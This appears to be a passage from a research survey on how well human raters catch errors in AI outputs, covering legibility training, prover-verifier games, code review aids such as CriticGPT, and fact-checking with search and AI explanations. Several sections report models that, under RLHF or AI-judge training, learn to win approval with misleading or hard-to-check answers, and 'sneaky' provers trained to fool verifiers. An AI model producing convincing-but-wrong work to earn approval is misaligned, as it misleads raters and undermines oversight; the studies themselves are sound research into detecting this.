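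A stronger check catches more of the mistakes a model already makes. If developers also use it for the training ratings, they stop rewarding mistakes that a weaker check would miss. The models trained on actual correctness are the extreme case. If a developer instead trains on three-minute verdicts and has experts spend an hour on a small sample afterwards, the experts may find the mistakes that training rewarded but will not have prevented them.

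### Correct solutions that raters could not follow

Raters can also get worse when nobody rewards the model for convincing them. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was correct.

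Kirchner and colleagues had 75 raters judge solutions from the untrained model and from two later stages of training. Raters had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator, scratch paper, the internet or an AI assistant. The instructions warned them that they might not have time to read everything. Each rater saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and worked for at most four hours, to limit practice effects and fatigue. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance. They collected 15,983 judgments across the whole study, including the part on their proposed remedy.

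Raters reliably distinguished the untrained model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. As training continued, they became less accurate and took longer to judge a solution correctly. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a developer would most need accurate raters.

The 45-second limit probably explains much of the decline in accuracy. A longer solution leaves less time for each line, and most adults with ten minutes and a calculator could solve a school mathematics problem themselves. Every rater had the same limit, so the experiment did not test this. The reported accuracy also combines right and wrong solutions, so the decline could come from raters approving more wrong solutions, rejecting more right ones, or both.

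These results seem to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that raters did not become much easier to fool when the model was trained on actual correctness. The tasks and limits differed, and both results make sense if rewarding correctness removes the model's incentive to persuade without giving it an incentive to be clear. On Wen and colleagues' reading task, training on correctness likewise produced weak arguments that left raters unsure.

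Ordinary reward models may not give models an incentive to write legible reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reward models' scores with how useful a model's reasoning was to weaker models. The two were almost unrelated on 1,761 problems that all 12 models in the comparison had solved.

### Training a model to be easy to check

Kirchner and colleagues tried to add this incentive without asking people to rate outputs during training. They used a much smaller model, the verifier, as a stand-in for a limited rater. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The large model then writes solutions in either a helpful or a sneaky role. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that do. The researchers add the new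 solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. In the main study, human raters also judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained model's, and far more of them were correct. However, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful model solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

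There is much weaker evidence that training a model in the sneaky role, to fool a small verifier, makes it better at fooling people. Kirchner and colleagues report that people became worse at judging the sneaky model's deliberately flawed solutions from round to round, but this result comes from an earlier pilot that they call potentially flawed. Only 10 raters took part, with a minute per solution, and they worked through the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could have lowered their accuracy in the later rounds, and practice could have hidden part of a real decline.

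The method also needs problems with known answers, because the researchers must know whether each solution is right before they can reward it. They hoped that clear writing learned on such problems would carry over to other problems, but did not test this.

Kim and Lee found a way to avoid the loss of accuracy. They trained one model only to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions to be easier to check, without changing the answers. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the rewritten solutions on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. They ran no experiments with people, so it is unknown whether raters would judge the rewritten solutions more accurately.

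### Raters who learn the outcome later

The closest follow-up with human participants is *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which studied advice instead of passages or programs. The researchers trained some shopping assistants on ratings given right after a conversation, and others on ratings given after the evaluator had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the product the customer bought met their requirement. An AI model supplied the ratings for training, but 200 people then tested the finished assistants.

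Participants had to find a product with a certain feature, such as a screen with 8K resolution. They could not see the features, so they had to ask the assistant about them. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and all participants rated the assistant again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
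|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The regret rate reflects how often buyers chose to return the product. Participants first rated the two assistants almost equally, although one misled them far more often. More time to think would hardly have helped, because nothing they could see revealed the missing feature. A single fact about the product was enough to tell the assistants apart. Customers in a real shop could often look this fact up before buying, so the experiment overstates how helpless they would be, but it is a fairly good model of a rater who has only the conversation to go on.

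*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language both increased after RLHF. More than 80% of the trained model's responses received the highest satisfaction score. In a marketplace test, the model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims after training, and more often made statements that were literally true but misleading.

AI judges can be fooled too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), models earned high reward from an AI judge despite giving wrong answers. Without debate, accuracy declined as training continued, but it stayed near its peak when two models debated in front of the judge. The debating models took longer to reach that peak, partly because the researchers had to slow their learning to keep training stable.

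## What running the code reveals in programming experiments

A rater can check a program by running it, and the result doesn't depend on how tidy the code is or how confident the explanation sounds. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted an error in a program that converts numbers, so that it used base 8 when the user asked for base 16. A reader could easily overlook one wrong number in about a hundred lines of code, but running the program to convert 20 to base 16 would reveal the error, because it returns 24 instead of 14.

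### How many tests an error can survive

Running a program exposes an error only if the rater tries an input that makes the program fail. The faulty converter gives the right answer for every number from 0 to 7, so a rater who tried only 3 and 5 would miss the error.

Let f be the share of the inputs a rater might try on which a wrong program fails. If the rater picks n of these inputs independently, the probability that the program passes every test is:

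P(all tests pass) = (1 − f)^n

| Share of inputs that fail (f) | Passes 3 tests | Passes 10 tests | Passes 34 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 51.2% | 10.7% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 0.05 | 85.7% | 59.9% | 17.5% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 97.0% | 90.4% | 71.1% | 299 |

Three tests will therefore usually catch a program that fails on half of all inputs but miss one that fails on one input in 20. If a rater needs a minute to write a test and work out the right result, 59 tests take about an hour. The column for 34 tests matches the average number per problem in APPS, so even a gold label could be wrong for a program that rarely fails. But the people who write official tests usually look for awkward cases, so their tests probably catch more faults than randomly chosen inputs would.

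Raters probably do worse than the formula predicts, because their tests are not independent. Someone who has tried a list of three numbers learns little from trying a list of four.

Wrong programs also differ in how often they fail. Suppose half of them fail 50% of tests and the other half fail 5%. Three tests catch 51% of the wrong programs, but three more catch only another 12%, because most of the remaining programs rarely fail. Training a model to pass easy tests also favors programs that rarely fail, which may be part of the reason the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study approved 48% of the trained model's wrong programs even though they could run them.

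A rater can improve her chances of catching a faulty program by choosing better tests instead of running more of them. If a program mishandles empty lists, ties or negative numbers, a rater who tries those inputs is much more likely to trigger the error with each test than one who tries only ordinary inputs. She still has to know the correct result and notice when the program returns something else.

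### Cheaper ways to see what a program does

In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested an editor that shows the values of a program's variables beside each line and updates them as the user types. They assigned 17 people, mostly students, to two groups. Eight used the live display, while the other nine had to press a button to run the code and add print statements to see intermediate values.

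Participants had ten minutes for each of two tasks, and each task came with five AI suggestions. The first task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie. None of its suggestions was fully right. The second task was to compute statistics from a table about dogs, and two of its suggestions were right.

Three people in the group without the live display submitted a wrong program for the letter task without realizing it was wrong, which the researchers counted as over-reliance. On the dog task, three people in the same group ran out of time before they could tell which suggestions worked. The researchers called this under-reliance, although slowness could equally explain it. Nobody with the live display had either problem.

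Of the three who submitted a wrong program, one had not run any code. The other two had each run a single suggestion on the supplied string without noticing that the string contained a tie. One of them had chosen the suggestion partly because it was wrongly commented as resolving ties alphabetically. Five of the eight people with the live display discovered the problem by looking at the intermediate values, where two pairs had the same count.

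The groups were too small to show reliably whether the live display prevented failures. On each task, three people without the display failed and nobody with it did, a difference that would occur by chance about one time in five. The evidence looks stronger when counted by person, since five of the nine people without the display failed at least once and none of the eight with it did. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but this calculation combines two different kinds of failure after the results were known. The display made no significant difference to how quickly people finished or how confident they were. It requires a short, complete program and a suitable input, and in this experiment the researchers supplied an input that revealed the error.

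Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried to supply such inputs automatically. Their tool, TiCoder, has a language model write several candidate programs and a set of tests. It then looks for tests that some candidates pass and others fail, and scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger. If two of five candidates pass a test and three fail, the score is 2/3, while a test that all five pass scores zero. The user decides whether the expected result in the best-scoring test is right, and the tool discards the candidates that conflict with that decision.

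Fifteen people, most of them doctoral students, each completed three tasks, using a different version of the tool for each. They had up to 15 minutes per task to find the one correct program among five, and could always copy and run the code. They judged correctly 40% of the time with no supplied tests and 84% of the time with two tests to accept or reject, and they took no longer with the tests. *Intent Formalization*, a 2026 paper that presents the same result, overstates the participants' experience by describing them as professional developers.

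Some of this gain came from having fewer programs to inspect, because the tests eliminated one or two of the wrong ones. That can't be the main reason, though, because someone guessing at random among the remaining three or four programs would be right only 5 to 13 percentage points more often than someone guessing among all five.

Without the supplied tests, two participants wrote their own for one task but could not find an input that exposed the error. Another never ran the code. Across all tasks, time spent had almost no correlation with correctness. One participant got every task right but took relatively long, working through every suggestion by hand, forming a theory about each error and then testing it.

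A third version of the tool asked participants to supply the expected result themselves. They judged correctly 64% of the time, which the researchers could not reliably distinguish from the 40% without tests. One test asked for the smallest whole number, starting from 0, missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Half the participants said 3, but the right answer is 0. Everyone shown the test with 0 already filled in accepted it. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have noticed the error if the tool had filled in 3. A model that writes both the program and its tests could therefore mislead a rater with the tests as well as the program.

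### Programmers who mostly read

Programmers often judge code without running much of it. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave 12 people, 11 of them students, pairs of answers to programming questions. One answer in each pair came from ChatGPT and the other from a person on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. ChatGPT's answer was wrong for five of the eight questions. Participants had 20 minutes in total and judged about five pairs each. They could search the web and run code, but they could not look up the original discussion.

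Participants failed to recognize 39% of ChatGPT's wrong answers as wrong. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those preferred answers were wrong. ChatGPT was wrong on 63% of the questions overall, so there is no sign that participants favored its correct answers.

Ten of the 12 participants said they had read through the answers looking for flaws in the reasoning. All 12 also tested code from at least one answer, so the study does not show how well people catch errors by reading alone. Seven said that logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had led them to believe wrong answers, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors, but with so few participants they could have missed one.

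Participants would not have caught every mistake even if they had run all the code. Kabir and colleagues also examined 517 ChatGPT answers and found errors in 52%. Among the wrong answers, 54% had a conceptual error, meaning ChatGPT had misunderstood the question, and only 28% had an error in the code. Code that solves the wrong problem can still run without errors, so to notice the mistake, a rater has to compare what the program does with what the person asking wanted.

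Developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when finishing the task is the priority, according to earlier work cited in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), a published study plan. Labeling code as AI-generated may make them look at it for longer. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, parts of which were falsely labeled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labeled parts for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex, but did not scan them more thoroughly. The researchers planted errors to make the task realistic, but they did not measure how many the participants found and supplied no tests, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time was useful.

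### Reviewers who get help from an AI critic

A rater can have an AI model point out possible errors instead of running the code herself. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to do this. They tested it alongside the contractors who rated ChatGPT's outputs for OpenAI, so this is one of the few experiments with working raters.

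Contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug, so that the errors were known in advance. They also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the programs, taking about 50 minutes on each. They could run the code and consult manuals.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. The reviewers had nearly an hour, and the programs were short enough to read and run repeatedly in that time, but this did not make up for not knowing what to look for. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries, and finally to the difficulty of some bugs. The result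 does not give a false positive rate, because the reviewers wrote comments instead of approving or rejecting programs.

Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than reviewers working alone, and found about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself. They often deleted its comments but seldom added their own. On programs with errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, other contractors preferred the assisted reviews to the unassisted ones 60% of the time.

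CriticGPT also raised many more false alarms than people did, including nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints. Reviewers working with it removed some of them, so their reviews contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own but more than the reviews of people working alone. Part of CriticGPT's advantage came from making more claims, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug. False alarms can lead a rater to reject correct programs, so a critic can lower her false positive rate (the share of incorrect programs she accepts) and still raise her evaluation error rate.

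The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had marked as flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, people who saw its comments agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second rater reviewed answers marked flawless without seeing any comments, they judged that 6% deserved a substantially lower rating. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some raters may also have been persuaded by a false complaint.

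Comments from an early critic model did not significantly help contractors judge the hardest programs. Researchers collected pairs of solutions to programming-competition problems, one right and one wrong, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. The model that wrote the solutions had needed many attempts to solve such hard problems, whereas the critic made only one attempt at each review.

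Tufano and colleagues show how an AI review can narrow what people look for. They had 29 developers review small programs with planted problems, most of them in structure or documentation rather than behavior. Everyone could run the programs and their basic tests. Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those who started from a ChatGPT review also reported a median of 50%, although that review already contained 42% of the problems on average. Had they kept those and found half of the rest, they would have reported about 71%. They concentrated on the lines ChatGPT had mentioned, and its review missed problems such as a converter's use of base 8. The researchers suggest showing the AI review only after developers have finished their own.

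Some developers also received a review that listed every planted problem and were told that an AI tool had written it. They typically reported all the problems but saved no time, because they still had to check each comment against the code.

The cost of checking comments is central to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, in which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a later OpenAI reviewer. They judge a comment by its expected value:

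value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a missed bug would take up 60 minutes later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment is worth making only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being correct. The team accepted some missed bugs so that developers would keep using the reviewer.

They also found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could run code and read the whole project instead of seeing only the proposed change. Because they added both abilities at the same time, the result does not show how much running the code contributed. They warn that teams may treat a review without complaints as a guarantee.

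A critic's verdict can also be less reliable than its comments. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong code changes in one setting, even though it had described the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have treated the affected behavior as outside the task's requirements. A rater who read those comments might have caught errors that were not apparent from the verdicts alone.

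### The missing comparison

In the experiments by Ferdowsi et al., Fakhoury et al. and Tufano et al., the people with less help could still run code. These studies therefore measure the effect of making it easier to run or choose tests, not the effect of being able to run code at all. The test with competition problems prohibited running code but had no matching group that was allowed to.

*To Run or Not to Run* (2026) reports only a small difference in how many bugs AI coding agents fixed when they could execute code and when they could not. The agents were already good at finding the faulty file, and the results of a run often did not show how to correct a failed attempt. This is weak evidence about raters, who don't know beforehand whether there is a bug.

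The programs in these experiments also came from ordinary models or contained errors that people had planted. No study appears to have varied whether raters could run the code when judging programs from a model whose training had made its errors harder to catch. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study might have approved even more wrong programs if they couldn't run code. They might also have approved fewer, because a hard-to-follow program can look suspicious until it passes three easy tests.

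A trial could randomly assign programmers to only read the code, write their own tests, or use tests someone else had chosen. If one method reduced the false positive rate from 48% to 33%, researchers would need about 170 verdicts on wrong programs in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With an equal number of correct programs mixed in and ten minutes per verdict, rating would take about 113 hours across the two groups. The trial would actually need somewhat more verdicts and hours, because verdicts by the same person tend to be similar.

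## Experiments that give raters search or the source text

A rater who doubts a factual statement can look for a source. If she has the document that the statement summarizes, she can read the relevant part. Otherwise, she has to search the web. Both take time, so researchers have tested software that finds passages for the rater to read. Some of it also gives a verdict on whether the statement is true.

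### Passages compared with verdicts

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the effects of Wikipedia paragraphs and ChatGPT explanations with no help. It used 200 claims, half of them false, that people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool others. Eighty participants each judged 20 claims with no time limit. One group saw only the claims. Three other groups also saw ten relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, or both. The last group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. ChatGPT worked from the same ten paragraphs, and its single verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

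People without help were right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those given the paragraphs and 74% for those given the explanation. The explanation took less time to read, at 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 minutes for the paragraphs, but it no longer seems the better choice when the results are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
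|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People over-relied on the explanations, and those who read a wrong one did worse than people who had no help. Showing the paragraphs alongside the explanation eliminated the time savings and did not reliably reduce the harm. The figures in the right-hand column are imprecise because each group had 16 people and made only about 70 judgments on claims that ChatGPT got wrong. Those claims were probably also harder, since even people with the paragraphs did little better than chance on them.

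Average accuracy can favor the explanation even though it makes people easier to fool. If p is the share of claims on which the AI is right, the figures in the table give:

accuracy with explanation = 87p + 35(1 − p)

accuracy with paragraphs = 79p + 54(1 − p)

The two options give equal average accuracy when the AI is right about 70% of the time. If it is right more often than that, a manager who looks only at average accuracy will choose the explanation, although raters who read it will accept about two thirds of the AI's wrong verdicts.

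The most common reason people rejected a wrong explanation was that it contradicted itself. Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an early model whose explanations sometimes supported one verdict but gave the other. Raters can't count on this clue with better models. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training had already made a small model's arguments more consistent.

### Checking an answer against its source

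The same difference appears when the source is a single document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, had 162 people check facts that an AI model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers planted these errors by asking the model for plausible wrong answers and editing them to match the right ones in form and detail.

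One group could read and search the whole article. Another saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer. The last group saw only an AI explanation, and the instructions said that a different AI had checked the answer. In fact, the researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, right or wrong. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer instead, and the researchers kept those objections.

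Irons and colleagues report how often people were right overall and how often they accepted an answer. The share of wrong answers that people detected follows from these two figures. Accuracy counts the right answers that people accept plus the wrong ones they detect, while acceptance counts the right answers they accept plus the wrong ones they miss. Subtracting one from the other removes the right answers. If w is the share of answers that are wrong, then:

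share of wrong answers detected = (accuracy − acceptance + w) / 2w

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers detected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The groups did not differ reliably in overall accuracy, but raters who read the explanation accepted about 60% of wrong answers, compared with 26% for those who read the article and 19% for those who read the paragraphs. Raters who read the explanation also rejected hardly any right answers, and since most answers were right, this nearly made up for the errors they missed. A developer who measured only the evaluation error rate could easily have concluded that the explanation saved 20 seconds per answer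 with little loss of accuracy.

For short answers, such as a place, accuracy was about the same in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were more accurate than people with the explanation, and people with the paragraphs tended to reject the answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that three paragraphs may not have contained enough to confirm a longer answer, and that people preferred to reject answers they could not confirm. If so, selected passages would be less suitable for checking a long report, where the evidence for one sentence may be spread over many pages.

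Inattention cannot fully explain the result, because Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who had not opened the material. But the participants were members of the public reading short, accessible articles. People who compile data for a living might be less willing to accept an explanation without the source.

### Sources that people can open but may not read

Many AI products now show an answer, an explanation and links to sources together. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement with 208 people in *Show me the evidence*. For each of eight claims, participants saw an AI verdict and how certain the AI was, and some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. They had up to five minutes and could click to open two documents. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

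Raters relied on the AI's verdicts 73% of the time when the verdicts were right and 36% of the time when they were wrong. Neither kind of explanation reliably changed these rates. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have the evidence at hand. The explanations in their study quoted the documents, so raters could compare the two and notice a mismatch.

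However, all the groups had the documents, so the experiment does not show how much the documents protected people. Unsure participants could also choose to do more research instead of deciding, whereas participants in the other two experiments had to judge each claim true or false, or each answer correct or incorrect. Explanations did lead people to read less. Only 55% to 57% of participants who had an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who did not. Reading less could do more harm with longer documents or more misleading explanations.

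Explanations can also help people notice errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%. The explanation group agreed with 89.2% of the model's right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, the highest rates of any group.

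An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the question. An explanation of a historical or medical claim relies on facts that the reader may not be able to check without another source. This could explain the different results. Even on the LSAT, people failed to recover from more than half of the model's errors.

### Raters who can already search the web

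Jain and colleagues studied a task closer to real rating work. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers voted on the gold label for each sentence. Other raters, recruited online, could search the web freely. Individual raters in this group were right 75.1% of the time.

An AI fact-checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 87.7% of the time. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched for evidence on both sides, selected quotations, explained whether each claim was accurate and gave a verdict on the sentence. The researchers ran it up to 50 times on the same sentence and used the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, the fact-checker was right only about 60% of the time.

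People could contribute most on these 280 sentences. The researchers gave separate groups different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. The table shows the results for individual raters.

| What raters saw, besides their own searches | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
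| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% (calculated) | 69.8% |

The paper also gives 69.3% as the accuracy of raters without help, but its own breakdown fits 67.3% instead. With either figure, search results with quotations were the only form of help that reliably improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI fact-checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The reasoning and verdict helped more when they were right but lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points when they were wrong, which cancelled most of the benefit.

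The experiment shows that people who can search still benefit when someone selects good quotations for them. It does not show how much search itself helps, because every group could search. Search results without selected quotations gave 68.7%, hardly better than no help, and took raters the longest to get through. Showing two complete AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts gave 64.9%. That presentation contained at least twice as much text as any other, and the AI fact-checker had no training in arguing both sides.

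Raters relied too much on the AI even though they saw several warnings. The researchers also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got 80% right. These raters worked more slowly but were not reliably more accurate overall, and a wrong AI verdict with reasoning still misled them. Among raters who worked without AI material, the bonus seemed to raise accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI fact-checker got wrong.

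### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

Jain and colleagues then combined the AI fact-checker with the raters. They used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62%, which was the case for about 85% of the sentences. For each remaining sentence, they used the majority verdict of several raters.

This rule gave the right verdict for 89.3% of all 1,918 sentences when raters had only their own searches, and for 91.3% when they also saw the AI's search results and quotations. The AI alone was right for 87.7%. The 91.3% result means about 70 fewer errors than the AI made alone, with humans checking only 280 of the sentences.

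The rule can't correct the AI fact-checker's confident errors. The published figures imply the fact-checker was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences it kept, which leaves roughly 125 errors that no rater saw. Even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences perfectly, the combined accuracy would have been about 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the rule might do somewhat worse on new ones.

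The rule works only if low confidence is a good sign of error. That was true for these sentences. But if developers train a model on the combined verdicts, it might learn to make errors that the AI fact-checker confidently accepts, much as Wen and colleagues' model learned to pass easy tests.

### Practised raters who no longer needed the evidence

Practice may have contributed to the 91.3%. Some of the raters who saw quotations in that test had taken part before, whereas the unaided votes used for comparison came from the study's first wave. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a last wave that drew both unaided and assisted raters from the now more experienced pool.

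Unaided raters were now right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 doubtful sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier raters who saw quotations. Quotations no longer made a reliable difference. Showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Routing gave 90.3% accuracy with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations.

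A likely explanation is that people had learned how to check facts and where to look, but they were also working more slowly. Raters completed about 25 ratings per hour in the first wave, 14 in the second and 13 in the last, so the average time per rating rose from 2.4 to 4.6 minutes. Part of this slowdown came from the AI help, because every form of it made people take longer and most groups in the later waves received it. The published averages do not show how much the unaided raters slowed down.

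The people who came back may also have been better or more motivated than those who left. The improvement could therefore come from practice, extra time or a change in who took part. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign new and experienced raters to the same time budgets.

It is also unclear how much the improvement matters when several people vote. The paper gives both 80.6% and 84.7% for the majority vote in the first wave, while the last wave reached 85.8% with fewer votes per sentence. If the higher first-wave figure is correct, pooling the votes of quick, inexperienced raters had already provided most of the benefit that later came from practice.

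If a developer tests an assistant on newly hired raters, the result may therefore not hold a few months later. The assistants in this study also used an older model. A current AI fact-checker would probably find better evidence and make fewer errors, but raters would have less reason to doubt it when it was wrong.

### When searching makes people believe false news

Si and colleagues chose the Wikipedia paragraphs for their participants, and Irons and colleagues supplied the article. A rater who searches the open web may find unreliable sources. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested the common advice to check suspicious news by searching for it. They ran five experiments between 2019 and 2021 with popular news articles, most only a day or two old, and used the majority view of professional fact-checkers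 as the correct answer.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly encouraged some participants to search before judging. This raised the probability that they rated a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. In another experiment, people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer the other way. The effect of searching was about as large when new participants judged the same articles at least three months after publication.

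In the last experiment, participants had to search with Google, and a browser extension recorded their queries and the results. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points. Belief rose among people whose results included many unreliable sites, but people who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched.

Many poor results came from the words people searched for. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of this gap came from Google returning the false article itself, but excluding that article, the figures were still 57% and 18%.

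One article warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that used the full phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so it led mainly to sites that repeated the story. Researchers call a search term for which hardly any reliable pages exist a data void. Someone who searches for such a term sees several sites that appear to confirm the story, although they may have copied it from one another.

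This explanation fits the data, but Aslett and colleagues did not randomly assign people to good or bad search results. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search by pasting in the headline, and they may also have been easier to convince. The fact-checkers also often disagreed. When the researchers kept only articles on which a clearer majority of them agreed, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in some experiments.

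Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 points in the last. Searching can therefore reduce the evaluation error rate while raising the false positive rate. Given the effects in the first experiment, this would happen if fewer than about 56% of the articles were false. Raters who check mostly accurate AI answers could therefore make fewer errors overall when they search, but approve more of the wrong answers.

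Searching can also reduce false belief. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people found misleading videos less credible after an internet search, and their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These people had doubted the videos from the start, so they may have searched for reasons to reject them. One of Aslett and colleagues' experiments also dealt with COVID-19 but found that searching increased false belief, so the topic alone does not explain the difference.

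### Searching with the model's own words

Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, examined 765 of the searches that Aslett and colleagues had recorded for misleading articles. People who went on to believe the article kept using words from its headline from one search to the next. People who recognized it as misleading started with fewer of those words, used fewer still as they went on, and made slightly more searches (1.8 on average, compared with 1.5).

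Teaching people to search better with a short tip is hard. Elsweiler and colleagues gave 200 people a misleading article and a search engine, and showed most of them one of four tips, such as using their own words or making several searches. No tip reliably improved the quality of their search results. Of the people told to read all the search results before writing their next query, 78% recognized the article as misleading, compared with 60% of those given no tip. Each group had about 40 people and no test of this difference was planned, so the result is only a reason to study the tip further.

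Pasting a sentence from an AI answer into a search engine is much like pasting in a headline. If the model picked up a false claim from unreliable websites, searching for its wording may lead the rater back to those sites, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. If the model made the claim up, the rater may find no copies of it but plenty of genuine pages about the same people or places, and could mistake those for support. None of these experiments tested how often either mistake happens with AI answers.

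A rater can reduce the risk of being fooled by searching for the underlying facts instead of pasting the answer's sentence into a search engine. To check an answer that mentions an engineered famine, they could look up harvest forecasts or food prices, which reliable sources would report whether or not the answer was right. This takes longer than pasting, and raters paid per item have little reason to do it.

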